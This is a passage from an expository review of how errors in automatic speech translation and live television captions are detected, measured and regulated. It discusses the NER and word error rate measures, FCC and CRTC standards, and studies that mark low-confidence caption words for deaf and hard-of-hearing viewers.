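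Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested highlights on text that participants could read. The 45 participants read English translations of spoken French and could replace any sentence with a professional translation, losing points when they did. A separate program then used the resulting text to answer a question, and participants earned points if it answered correctly.

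| Aid | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Error highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlights led to the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people often replaced whatever the software had marked. Whether that is bad depends on the price of a professional translation. A patient with a dosage sheet might sensibly pay for a few unnecessary corrections. The highlights were also better than a real recipient could expect, because the software had a correct English version to work from. With only 15 people per aid, the differences are uncertain.

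The most direct check is to find out what the recipient has understood. In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) arranged 1,738 exchanges in which an English speaker recorded a short request and software translated it into written Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker answered up to ten questions about the translation, and a bilingual person marked the answers and scored the translation. The English speaker rated the translation's usability before and after seeing these results.

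Average ratings fell in every group once senders saw the results, by 0.19 points out of 5 for white Americans, 0.20 for Black Americans and 0.40 for Hindi speakers, whose translations were also worse. This suggests that senders were somewhat too optimistic without feedback from the other side. Their final ratings followed the share of correct answers (a correlation of 0.63) more closely than the bilingual person's overall score (0.56) or any of the automatic quality measures (0.42 to 0.49). But the senders had already seen the marked answers, so the correlation is better evidence of what persuades senders than of whether the questions measure real success.

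This kind of check takes the recipient's time and needs someone to mark the answers, and a bilingual person available to do that could review the translation instead. Software could mark the answers, but it would have to work in the recipient's language or translate the answers back, which could hide errors or introduce new ones. Even so, teach-back, in which the patient repeats the instructions, has a good chance of exposing the doubled dose. The sender cannot do this with a leaflet or a notice on a door.

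## Quality standards for live television captions

A deaf person watching live news has a few seconds to read each caption and cannot check it against the speech. Someone who can hear has to check the captions for them, usually after the broadcast and only for a sample of programmes.

### From speech to caption

American broadcasters traditionally captioned live television in three ways, which Thompson and colleagues describe in their study of caption measures. Stenographers type the speech as they hear it. Respeakers repeat everything into speech recognition software, which is more accurate with one clear voice than with a noisy studio. With the electronic newsroom technique, a station uses the newsreader's script as captions, so unscripted interviews have no captions unless staff add some text. Over the past decade, broadcasters have increasingly replaced stenographers and respeakers with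 fully automatic recognition. They argue that it makes no more errors than people do, but many viewers have complained about its quality.

In the recordings that Thompson and colleagues studied, the broadcasters' captions, most of them probably made by people, often left out whole stretches of speech. Automatic captions kept more of the words but often lacked speaker labels and got punctuation and unusual names wrong. A standard that penalises one kind of fault more than the other will therefore favour one captioning method.

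### The four American requirements

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates television captions. Its rules, in eCFR's *Closed captioning of televised video programming*, set four requirements:

- **Accuracy:** Captions must match the spoken words in order, with correct spelling, punctuation and numbers. They may paraphrase only when time is short. They must also identify speakers and describe sounds such as music where the picture does not show them.
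- **Timing:** Captions should appear when the speech begins, end roughly when it ends, and stay on screen long enough to read.
- **Completeness:** Captions should run from the beginning of the programme to the end.
- **Placement:** Captions must not cover faces, weather warnings or other important parts of the picture.

None of the four standards sets a numerical threshold. The FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2014), the order that introduced them, calls them "non-quantitative". For live programmes, the FCC considers each case separately, looking at how far errors kept viewers from following the programme and whether the broadcaster kept delays as short as the technology allowed.

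The rules list good practices for captioning companies, which include choosing their own measures, setting their own minimum standards and auditing samples of their work. In a worked example, 70 errors in 7,000 words make a programme 99% accurate, but the 99% only illustrates the calculation.

Enforcement usually starts with complaints. If the FCC notices a pattern of poor captions, the broadcaster has 30 days to explain what it has done about them. If the problem continues, the broadcaster must submit a plan, carry out spot checks and report the results 180 days later. The FCC can then fine the broadcaster, but viewers cannot sue. The FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2026), an order issued in August, cut some of the paperwork but left the duty to caption unchanged.

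Viewers can report gibberish, long delays and missing captions, but those who cannot hear the speech are unlikely to report a plausible sentence that nobody said. Complaints about interpreters have the same limitation.

### Canada, Britain and the 2026 bill

Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, requires captions on live English-language programmes to score at least 98 on the NER measure, which weights errors by severity. The requirement, set out in *English-language closed captioning mandatory quality standards* (2019), has been binding since 1 March 2020. It allows exceptions for isolated equipment failures and human errors, but not for repeated ones. Live captions in French have a separate target of 85%, according to the CRTC's *TV Access for People who are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*.

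The CRTC had required live captions to match 95% of the spoken words. Broadcasters reported in 2014 that none of the English-language channels complied. A working group of broadcasters, captioning companies and associations for deaf and hard-of-hearing people then looked for a better test. It argued that captioners who try to reproduce every word of fast speech fall behind and eventually drop long passages to catch up. One captioning company thought an NER score of 98 was too lenient and asked for 99, but the CRTC kept 98, the figure used in other countries.

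The CRTC also requires certified evaluators. Early in the working group's trial, evaluators with three hours of training gave inconsistent scores. Their scores became more consistent after the developer of the NER model trained and certified them.

In Britain, the score has less force. Thompson and colleagues list Britain among the countries whose regulators have adopted NER, citing *Measuring the quality of live subtitling*, a 2013 statement by the communications regulator, Ofcom. Ofcom then published a series of reports measuring the accuracy, speed and delay of sampled live subtitles. In its current best-practice guidance, Ofcom says only that broadcasters "should consider" quantitative models. It sets no minimum score for accuracy, but says that delay should average no more than 4.5 seconds across a provider's live programmes.

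The United States may eventually adopt numerical standards too. In April 2026, Senators Markey and Luján introduced the *Communications, Video, and Technology Accessibility Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would create a committee to recommend measures and minimum thresholds for the accuracy, timing, completeness and placement of live captions. The thresholds would have to be neutral between captioning methods. The FCC would also have to review its quality rules at least every four years. The bill does not choose a measure, and neither chamber has passed it. The House version is still in committee (LegiScan, 2026).

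### Word error rate, ACE2 and NER

The word error rate is the simplest of the three main measures. It counts substituted, deleted and inserted words as a percentage of the words spoken. A program can calculate it cheaply from the captions and a correct transcript. Every wrong word counts the same, whether it is "the" or the name of a medicine, and punctuation and speaker labels do not count.

*ACE2*, the second version of Automated Caption Evaluation, weights each error by how important the word is to the sentence and how far the wrong word is from the right one in meaning. It also allows for the effect on neighbouring words. If "kitchen area" becomes "kitten area", for example, "area" becomes harder to understand too. A score of 0 means no errors, and bad captions can score above 1.

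*Predicting the Understandability of Imperfect English Captions* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2019) found a correlation of 0.87 between ACE2 scores and deaf and hard-of-hearing people's judgements, compared with 0.11 for the word error rate. However, those judgements appear to come from the experiment in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2017), which compared pairs of texts with identical word error rates. The word error rate therefore had little chance of predicting which text people would prefer. On a new set of texts, ACE2's correlation was 0.55.

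*NER* stands for number, edition and recognition. Its formula is

NER = 100 × (N − E − R)/N,

where N is the number of words in the captions. E is the total penalty for edition errors, in which the captioner leaves something out or changes the meaning by paraphrasing. R is the total penalty for recognition errors, in which the captioner or the software gets a word wrong. Trained assessors compare the captions with the programme and decide how serious each error is. The standard version of the model has three weights.

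| Severity | Penalty | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.25 | A slip that the viewer can see through, such as a small misspelling |
| Standard | 0.5 | Lost information, or a word that makes no sense |
| Serious | 1 | A false statement that seems plausible |

A paraphrase that preserves the meaning carries no penalty. The definitions vary somewhat between countries, and the Canadian working group rewrote them for its own guidelines.

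These weights suit viewers who cannot hear the speech, because the largest penalty is for the errors they are least likely to notice. But assessing captions this way takes far more work than calculating a word error rate.

### A reversed warning that scores 99.5

Suppose a reporter describes a flood in 200 words and mentions that the tap water is not safe to drink. The caption reads "The tap water is now safe to drink". Every other word is right. The assessor classes the error as serious and deducts a full point:

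100 × (200 − 1)/200 = 99.5.

The passage scores 99.5, comfortably above 98, and its word error rate of 0.5% also looks excellent, but it could make someone ill. The report could contain four such reversals and still reach 98. Four minor punctuation errors would cost one point in total, the same as one reversal, so a passage with those errors and no false statement would also score 99.5.

NER is still useful for comparing two captioning companies over many hours. That comparison needs an average, and it makes sense for small errors to count towards it. But an average can hide a rare, dangerous mistake, as it could in the clinicians' ratings of LingualAI.

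### Seventy clips from live television

Thompson and colleagues tested whether the three measures agree with what viewers think. They recorded 70 clips of live television in the Washington area, each up to two minutes long, from news, finance, sport, talk shows and competitions. AppTek, a company that supplies broadcasters, used automatic speech recognition to make a second set of captions.

Viewers saw captions in four conditions: the broadcaster's captions with their original delay, the broadcaster's captions synchronised with the speech, AppTek's captions synchronised, and AppTek's captions about two seconds late. Each of the 216 participants watched 16 clips, four in each condition, and 86 of them repeated the survey with different clips, for a total of 4,832 rated viewings. After each clip, participants used seven-point scales to rate caption quality and how much they had understood.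 All of them used captions regularly, but 13% identified as hearing, and 57% of all participants used sound with captions at least some of the time.

A captioning company prepared correct captions, and two certified NER evaluators checked them and scored both sets against them.

| Measure | Broadcasters' captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean word error rate (lower is better) | 33.8 | 17.2 |
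| Mean ACE2 (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Mean NER (higher is better) | 95.28 | 94.34 |
| Clips with an NER score of 98 or more | 11 of 70 | 4 of 70 |

The automatic captions had about half the word error rate of the broadcasters' captions, yet their NER scores were slightly worse. In one news clip, the broadcaster's captions passed with an NER score of 98.06 despite a word error rate of 27.9, while the automatic captions failed with a score of 96.97 despite a word error rate of 4.7. This can happen because captioners can omit or rephrase a quarter of the words without losing much of the meaning. The NER evaluators also deducted points for the automatic captions' missing speaker labels and poor punctuation.

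The low pass rates call for some caution. Two serious errors in a 75-word clip bring the score below 98, but a whole programme with those errors might still pass. The evaluators also followed American style guidelines from when stenography was standard, so 98 may be harder to reach in this study than in Canada. Earlier evaluations of human-made American captions found averages above 98, and Thompson and colleagues could not tell whether quality had declined or their local channels were unusually poor. Even so, the mean of 95.28, equivalent to almost five penalty points per 100 words, is well below the threshold.

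### The effect of delay

Viewers hardly distinguished between the two kinds of captions when both were synchronised with the speech. Delay made a much larger difference.

| Captions | Mean quality rating (out of 7) | Mean understanding rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasters', synchronised | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Broadcasters', with original delay | 3.66 | 4.74 |
| Automatic, synchronised | 5.20 | 5.70 |
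| Automatic, about two seconds late | 4.81 | 5.49 |

The broadcasters' captions were 8.46 seconds late on average, nearly twice the British guideline. Among these clips, those with longer delays tended to lose more rating points (a correlation of −0.55). Hard-of-hearing viewers minded the delay most and rated the delayed broadcast captions about two points lower. They were more likely than deaf viewers to be listening as well as reading, and a late caption conflicts with what they hear.

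The results do not show that automatic captions would keep their advantage if both kinds had the same delay, because the captions and the delays both differed. The researchers chose AppTek's two-second delay themselves, and live systems may be slower.

Delay makes captions harder to check as well as less comfortable to follow. A viewer who cannot hear the reporter can use the reporter's lips, a map or a graphic as an indirect check on the caption, and Ofcom expects that most people who use subtitles lip-read to some extent. When the caption arrives eight seconds late, the map may have gone and the reporter is saying something else. One participant described seeing people on screen react, not knowing why, and then losing track of everything else while trying to find out.

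Shorter delays can make captions less accurate, because captioners need time to hear the end of a sentence and correct their mistakes. Ofcom accepts this trade-off and suggests that accuracy may take priority over speed for emergency announcements and news. Several participants in the American study preferred mistakes or gaps to delay, but they were commenting on captions in general and might choose differently for a flood warning.

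### How closely the measures follow viewers' ratings

Thompson and colleagues compared each clip's scores with its average quality rating, using only synchronised captions.

| Measure | Correlation for broadcasters' captions | Correlation for automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The minus signs appear because a higher word error rate or ACE2 score means worse captions. NER takes more work than the word error rate but was no better at predicting ratings. NER accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings between clips for broadcasters' captions (0.65 squared) and about 15% for automatic captions.

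Part of the drop could be because word error rates varied less from clip to clip for automatic captions, and a narrower range tends to weaken a correlation. This cannot explain the result for NER, because NER scores varied slightly more for automatic captions than for broadcasters' captions.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that none of the measures is neutral between ways of making captions, although the Senate bill would require neutrality. The word error rate makes automatic captions look far better than broadcasters' captions, and ACE2 makes them look somewhat better, but viewers saw little difference. NER makes broadcasters' captions look slightly better. This argument uses viewers' ratings as the standard of quality, so it depends on what those ratings measure.

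### What a viewer's rating measures

If a caption wrongly says that the tap water is now safe, a viewer might sincerely give it seven for quality and seven for understanding, because it was clear and on time and the viewer fully understood it.

Ratings therefore reflect how captions read and can miss fluent errors. Automatic recognition may produce more of these errors than people do, since it can turn a misheard phrase into ordinary words and sometimes adds text that nobody spoke. This could partly explain why accuracy and ratings are more weakly linked for automatic captions. Factors outside the three measures could also contribute, since none of the measures explained the low ratings for sports clips.

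The study weakly tests the first explanation, that people overrated automatic captions because they could not hear the mistakes. If that were right, participants who could hear should have liked automatic captions less. Instead, hearing and hard-of-hearing participants preferred them more strongly than deaf participants did, which suggests that hidden errors were not the main influence on the ratings. But there were only 28 hearing participants, and the comparison includes delayed clips, where the longer delay of the broadcasters' captions may have put off people who were listening.

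A better test would ask factual questions after each clip, such as whether the water was safe. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that rating one's own understanding is different from passing a comprehension quiz. Their two ratings were also correlated (0.72), so the understanding ratings provide little independent evidence of what people learned.

### The case for putting viewers first

Thompson and colleagues, all but one of whom are deaf or hard of hearing, still want viewers' experience to come first. They question the value of a measure if better scores do not improve anything for the people who use captions. For example, a broadcaster could lower its word error rate by switching to automatic recognition, and its viewers might notice no improvement.

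They also worry about what philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simple score replaces the richer aims it was meant to serve. Viewers' ratings of the same clip varied widely, often with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 to 2 points on the seven-point scale. A regulator that enforced one number might therefore push every broadcaster towards captions that suit some viewers and not others. Captions are also meant to let people enjoy a programme, and none of the three measures assesses that.

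Thompson and colleagues suggest that measurement should still be used to track progress towards complete captions, with every word and full information about speakers and sounds. Televisions and apps could then adapt the captions to each viewer. In the survey, about half the participants moved the captions when they had the chance, and most changed the text size or line length. The researchers also want regulators to deal with delay before accuracy scores, because delay is easier to solve and viewers strongly dislike it.

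The case for letting viewers' ratings decide is convincing on delay, placement and readability, which viewers judge best, but weaker on whether a caption matches what was said. An assessor who can hear the programme has information that many viewers lack, and relying on ratings alone would discard it. A regulator could instead use ratings to set standards for delay and display, and have assessors look specifically for false but plausible statements. It could publish the number of such statements per hour beside the NER score, since good punctuation elsewhere can raise the score and hide them. Assessors already classify errors by severity, so this would add little work.

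Viewers can also become assessors. During the Canadian consultation, a consultancy described a project to train deaf and hard-of-hearing people as certified NER evaluators, alongside hearing people from deaf families. Those who cannot hear the programme would need a reliable transcript, but they could judge, as viewers, which errors matter.

### What an audit of samples can find

The Canadian working group proposed that each broadcaster continue to test two programmes a month, one news and one from a genre typical of its live output. Broadcasters would report the results every year and explain what they would do about any programme that scored below 98.

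The choice of programme can decide the result of a caption audit. In the scores that Thompson and colleagues published for each clip, broadcasters' captions averaged 98.0 for news and 93.6 for sport. Seven of the 12 news clips reached 98, but none of the 13 sports clips did. An audit of news alone would make a channel's captions look much better than they are for sport.

A captioning company that audits its own files can also miss errors that arise later. Captions pass through several pieces of equipment before they reach viewers, and errors can enter at any stage. Thompson and colleagues avoided this problem by recording what a cable customer would receive.

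Sampling is good at finding common problems if the programmes are chosen sensibly. According to AI-Media (2025), a captioning company, a ten-minute sample can reliably indicate the NER score of a whole programme. That is plausible when errors are frequent and evenly spread. At 150 words a minute, the sample contains 1,500 words, and captions that score 95 would lose 75 points in it. An assessor would be very unlikely to miss so many errors, and the broadcaster could then retrain its captioners, give them lists of names in advance or change supplier.

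Sampling is likely to miss rare errors. If an hour-long programme contains one reversed warning, a random ten-minute sample has a one in six chance of including it. If the assessor samples two such programmes, the chance of finding at least one of the two errors is about 31%. Even if the assessor finds one, a single serious error lowers the score for 1,500 words by only 0.07 points, so the programme could easily pass.

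Software may make it affordable for a broadcaster to score every programme instead of two a month. Thompson and colleagues cite research in which language models' assessments agreed substantially with those of human NER assessors. But the software needs a correct transcript to compare with the captions. If another speech recognition system produces that transcript, both systems may transcribe "not" as "now", and the comparison will not reveal the error.

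Even a perfect audit gives live viewers only a general idea of how far to trust the channel. It does not show which captions are wrong, which coloured marks on doubtful words are meant to show, and its results arrive after the viewer has acted. People who watch later can benefit more. Ofcom recommends that broadcasters review live subtitles before repeating a programme, and the Senate bill would hold live programmes to the standard for recorded ones if they are available online more than 48 hours after they first air.

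Current American rules help live viewers a little more by requiring broadcasters to publish a phone number and email address for immediate caption problems, which is useful if the captions freeze or vanish. Under the FCC's good practices, broadcasters also monitor captions during the programme, but only to check that they are present.

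## Marking doubtful words in automatic captions

Someone reading live captions needs to know which words to doubt while those words are still on screen. Speech recognition software already calculates a *confidence score* for each word, usually between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the word is to be right. Captions normally don't show these scores. Since at least 2013, researchers have tried colouring, underlining or italicising low-scoring words in captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

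### From a score to a mark

Modern recognition software builds up its text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every candidate a raw score, based on the sound and on the words so far. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the raw score of candidate i. Suppose that after "The water is", the candidates "now", "not" and "no" have raw scores of 4, 3 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the software prints "now" with a confidence of 0.72. Because the score depends partly on context, a wrong word that suits the sentence can still score highly.

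*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) notes that current software tends to give confidence scores that are too high. One remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by the same number before applying the formula. Dividing by 2 would lower the score for "now" to 0.57. Scaling can improve calibration, but it lowers the scores of right and wrong words alike, so it does little to separate them. Developers can also train a second program to estimate confidence. According to Kuhn and colleagues, no method has proved superior.

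The software marks every word that scores below a set threshold. In an invented example, a passage of captions has 100 words on screen, 10 of them wrong.

| Threshold | Wrong words marked | Right words marked | Wrong words left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 22 | 2 |

With the lower threshold, half the marks are false alarms and half the wrong words are unmarked. Raising the threshold marks three more wrong words, but also 17 more correct ones. The reader then sees 30 marks in 100 words, nearly three-quarters of them false alarms.

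Neither threshold helps with a word the software left out. If a reporter says "The bridge is not open" and the software drops "not", the caption reads "The bridge is open". The reporter said each of those four words, so they may all deserve high scores, and the missing word isn't there to underline. If the imaginary passage also lacks two spoken words, the lower threshold exposes 5 of the 12 errors. Some researchers have tried to improve scores around missing words. Software could in principle mark a suspicious gap, but it would first have to detect that it had missed something.

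### Studies with deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers

*Evaluating Alternatives for Better Deaf Accessibility to Selected Web-Based Multimedia* (Shiver and Wolfe, 2015) tested colour coding with 95 deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Participants watched, without sound, a newsreader present four mock news stories adapted from school reading tests. In the colour-coded version, words were white if the software was fully confident and darker if it was less confident. After each story, participants answered multiple-choice questions about it and could replay the video while answering. *Improving Deaf Accessibility to Web-based Multimedia* (Shiver, 2013) gives the full design.

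| Captions | Word error rate | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, colour-coded | 20% | 71% |
| Automatic, plain | 12% | 69% |
| None | – | 56% |
| Corrected by hand | 0% | 62% |

The two automatic versions did not differ significantly, so Shiver and Wolfe concluded that colour coding neither helped nor harmed. This is weak evidence that colour coding has no effect, because each kind of caption came with a different story and the colour-coded captions contained more errors. Colour might have made up for the extra errors, or the story shown with the colour-coded captions might have had easier questions.

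The other two scores also suggest that the test was crude. Participants got more than half the questions right without any captions, partly because they could answer some, such as one about the danger of mushrooms, using common sense. They scored lower with the corrected captions than with the faulty ones, perhaps because the corrected captions lacked punctuation and capitals, or because those captions always came last and participants were tired.

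Comprehension quizzes often miss differences between captions. *Methods for Evaluation of Imperfect Captioning Tools by Deaf or Hard-of-Hearing Users* (Berke, Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2018) compared seven ways of measuring caption quality with 107 participants. Quizzes were useful for distinguishing captions with about 5% of words wrong from those with about 50% wrong, but not from those with about 15% wrong. The benefit of colouring a few doubtful words could easily be too small for such a quiz to detect.

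After watching the colour-coded story, 68 of the 95 participants in the 2015 study disagreed that the colours had helped them understand it. At the end of the study, though, 73 said they would want colour coding on automatic captions that contained errors. They may have liked the idea but not this version, in which the least certain words were also the hardest to read.

Another group of researchers looked for a better way to mark uncertain words. *Making the Best of Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition for Captioning One-on-One Meetings* (Berke, Kafle and colleagues, 2017) describes a pilot in which 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing students and 11 hearing students watched a simulated business meeting split into 12 parts, each with a different caption style. The styles included bold, italics, underlining, changes of colour or size, and removing uncertain words. The researchers found no significant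 differences, but the pilot helped them choose styles for a larger study.

In *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017) showed 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing people captions with an average word error rate of 23.2%. Uncertain words appeared in italics, underlined, in bold yellow or unmarked. Participants significantly preferred the unmarked captions to each of the other styles, and 86.4% ranked them first. The most common complaint was that the markings were distracting, since viewers were already dividing their attention between the captions and the person speaking. Thirteen participants also disliked that the marked captions differed from the style they knew from television.

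Participants thought the marked captions were less accurate than the plain ones, although the error rates were the same. Nearly a quarter of the words were wrong, so the marks would have made people's trust more accurate if they had assumed the plain captions were almost perfect. But the marks could have made people reject too much if they were already suspicious. The researchers would have to compare each person's estimate with the true error rate to know which happened. The results also concern preference, so they do not show whether the marks helped or hindered people's understanding of the meeting.

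In the same year, *Eye Movements of Deaf and Hard of Hearing Viewers of Automatic Captions* (Rathbun, Berke and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of displaying confidence, using eye tracking as well as viewers' responses. Eye tracking can pick up distractions too brief for viewers to remember. But the results are hard to interpret, because a long pause on an underlined word could mean that the viewer was usefully working out what the speaker had said, or that the mark had held them up.

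### Nine recognition systems in 2025

The early studies used software that is now out of date, and better scores might have made the marks more useful. Kuhn and colleagues therefore tested nine newer systems on 90 three-minute recordings in English. They compared every word with a correct transcript and checked whether low scores identified the errors.

| System | Word error rate | Marks that were on wrong words | Wrong words that were marked | Separation (AUC) |
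|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 52% | 56% | 0.87 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 46% | 36% | 0.78 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 55% | 59% | 0.86 |
| Google | 24% | 41% | 50% | 0.68 |
| IBM | 15% | 52% | 60% | 0.84 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 49% | 64% | 0.87 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 49% | 50% | 0.80 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 54% | 41% | 0.69 |
| Whisper | 8% | 48% | 54% | 0.83 |

The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong word has a lower score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 would be no better than chance. All nine systems were above 0.5, some by a wide margin. But right words are so much more common than wrong ones that marking even a small share of them produces as many marks as the errors do.

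IBM's average confidence score of 0.87 roughly matched its error rate of 15%, but almost half of the words it marked were correct. Google's scores were less well calibrated, averaging 0.94 with an error rate of 24%.

A live captioning service would probably do worse than the table suggests. Kuhn and colleagues chose the best threshold for each transcript after finding out which words were wrong, which nobody can do during a broadcast. Those thresholds averaged 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google, and varied between recordings captioned by the same system. The researchers also had to exclude 7,489 missing words, which have no score. Judging from the error rates, these were a little under a fifth of all errors. A system that marks half of the wrong words on screen would therefore mark only about 40% of all its errors.

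Newer software may produce better scores. If it makes fewer errors but its scores are no better at separating right words from wrong ones, a larger share of the marks will be false alarms, as with any monitor. If the imaginary 100-word passage had 2 wrong words instead of 10, the lower threshold would mark one wrong word and about five right ones.

Kuhn and colleagues also tested whether marks help people correct captions. Thirty-six hearing German speakers edited three transcripts from OpenAI's recogniser Whisper while listening to the recordings, which they could not replay. About 6% of the words were wrong. Each person worked once without marks, once with wavy red underlining on about 4% of the words, and once with underlining on 13–21%.

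| Marks | Reduction in word error rate | Rating of transcript quality (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 5.9 |
| About 4% of words | 48% | 5.8 |
| 13–21% of words | 45% | 5.4 |

None of these differences was significant. The sparing marks attracted attention, since participants were more likely to change a marked word than an unmarked one, but participants did not correct more errors overall. Eighteen people preferred the sparing marks, 16 preferred none and four preferred the dense ones. (These add up to 38 rather than 36, apparently because two undecided people were counted twice.) Of the 16 who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they had come to ignore them.

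The marks may be more helpful than the test showed, because participants had to listen, read and type at the same time and may have run out of time to fix errors they had noticed. Kuhn and colleagues expect the marks to be just as ineffective when people can correct captions without time pressure, but they did not test this.

### Why marks have helped so little

The simplest explanation is that the scores are too inaccurate. If so, even people who can hear the speech should gain little from the marks, and more accurate marks should help everyone. The German experiment fits the first prediction. The second is still open, because none of these studies gave deaf viewers marks on exactly the words that were wrong.

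It could also be that readers have no way to act on a mark. A deaf viewer who sees "thirteen" underlined cannot listen again to find out whether the reporter said "thirty". Unlike the sender of a highlighted translation, caption readers can read the marked word and sometimes guess the right one from context. In a meeting, they can also ask the speaker. But a television viewer often has only the context, which doesn't help with a number or a name.

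If this were the main problem, marks should work well for people who know what the speaker said. The German editors could hear the speech and change any word, yet they corrected no more errors with marks than without them. Results were slightly more encouraging in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025), in which 48 people dictated sentences, listened to the software read back what it had recognised, and decided whether it contained a mistake. They judged correctly 85% of the time when the software slowed down for low-confidence results, 80% when it always spoke at normal speed and 76% when it always spoke slowly. Only the difference between 85% and 76% was statistically significant. Knowing what was said may therefore make a confidence signal more useful, but the gain over normal-speed playback was small and could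 have been due to chance.

The third explanation is divided attention. Captions disappear within seconds, and a deaf viewer also has to watch the speaker, a map or a slide. *Helping Students Keep Up with Real-Time Captions* (2014) includes an eye-tracking record of a deaf student who followed the captions in a lecture and then had too little time to study the slide. On this view, reading a mark takes time that the viewer doesn't have, which fits the complaints about distraction in the study of 107 people.

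But readers do not object to every mark. Kafle, Yeung and Huenerfauth (2019), in *Evaluating the Benefit of Highlighting Key Words in Captions*, underlined important words in lecture captions instead of doubtful ones. Thirty deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers rated these captions easier to read and follow than plain ones, and less demanding. Underlining the important words lets readers skim the rest, whereas readers who see a doubtful word underlined have to work out what was said. This added work may matter more than the change in the text's appearance. However, the researchers had also chosen the style and number of marks with deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers beforehand, and the study again collected ratings and did not test comprehension.

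Poor scores best explain why marks did not help people find more errors, because that result held even for people who could hear. Divided attention better explains why live viewers dislike the marks. An experiment could separate these explanations by having a person mark only the wrong words and showing the captions both live and on video that viewers can pause. If perfect marks did not improve viewers' understanding of live captions, better scores would not be enough.

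### Whether to offer marks anyway

Even so, there is a good argument for letting deaf readers choose whether to see the marks. Hearing viewers can often notice a wrong caption by ear, and human interpreters can say when they are unsure. The software has some information about which words are doubtful, and developers who hide it are deciding for deaf people that they are better off without it. Some participants in the study of 107 people said that marks made them more aware of errors and helped them understand how the technology works. In the 2018 study by Berke and colleagues, the strongest readers noticed about twice as many errors as the weakest, so weaker readers might gain the most from marks, though they might also find them the hardest to cope with.

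Making the marks optional would remove much of the distraction, since people who dislike them could leave them off, but it would not prevent false reassurance. If the software marks only half of the wrong words, a reader may assume that the rest are safe, and the unmarked errors could do more harm than they would in plain captions. Kuhn and colleagues warn that scores can mislead people who do not know how they work, and cite earlier research in which marks drew users' attention away from some errors. Anyone who turns the marks on should therefore be told that many errors, including all missing words, will be unmarked.

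A single alert about the captions as a whole might be more useful during a live event. In the tests of nine systems, recordings with lower average confidence scores tended to have higher word error rates, with moderate to strong correlations (−0.42 to −0.88). An app could show a small symbol when the average over the last few minutes was low. The viewer could then ask someone to move the microphone closer or request a human captioner, without puzzling over individual words. Viewers could still miss a single warning whose meaning was reversed in otherwise clear captions, and none of these studies tested such a symbol with deaf viewers.

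Marks on individual words may suit a saved transcript better, since a deaf person can read it at their own pace. A hearing colleague could replay only the marked passages. In the imaginary 100-word passage, with the lower threshold, they would check 10 words and find 5 of the 12 errors. That is much less work than checking the whole recording, but it would miss 7 errors, which is too many for a transcript of medical instructions.

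## Correcting captions by the speaker or by a second AI system

A deaf person reading captions often cannot tell which words are wrong, but the person who spoke them usually can. If speakers can see the captions, they can act as a secondary monitor. Many transcription services now also use a language model to correct their text. Often that model has only the text. It may spot a sentence that makes no sense, but catching a wrong sentence that reads well requires evidence of what was said from outside the text, such as the recording, the speaker's memory or a repetition.

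### Speakers who can see the captions

In *Towards Improving Real-Time Head-Worn Display Caption Mediated Conversations with Speaker Feedback*, Kang, Layton and colleagues (2024) staged visits to a driving licence office. Twenty hearing participants each renewed a licence twice, giving invented names, addresses and numbers from a card. The clerk wore smart glasses that displayed automatic captions, and filled in the form from the captions alone. In one conversation, a phone also showed the participant the captions.

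Participants who could see the captions corrected errors unprompted 3.15 more times per conversation, and the clerk asked for 1.85 fewer repetitions. They therefore repeated themselves slightly more overall, but they caught errors the clerk had no reason to question, such as a plausible wrong digit. The finished forms contained an average of 3.6 wrong characters when the captions were hidden and 1.15 fewer when they were visible. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the paper also reports an average of 1.5 with visible captions, which would be a drop of 2.1.

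With visible captions, the conversations took 429 seconds instead of 399, and participants rated their workload at about 29 out of 100 instead of 18. Seven of the 20 participants preferred not to see the captions. Some disliked looking at a phone instead of the clerk, and some were uneasy about giving private details aloud.

The clerk was a hearing researcher, who could hear the right answers and may not have completely ignored them. Participants who saw the captions in their first conversation also made fewer mistakes in the second, when the captions were hidden. They had probably learned how to speak to the software, so a little practice with visible captions might provide some of the benefit without the continuing distraction.

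### A listener who edits the captions

Speech recognition software often makes mistakes when captioning deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2026) describes a captioning system in which a hearing listener edits wrong words or marks doubtful ones, and the speaker can accept, change or undo each edit. The system then writes short sentences containing the corrected words, the speaker records them, and the recogniser trains on the recordings.

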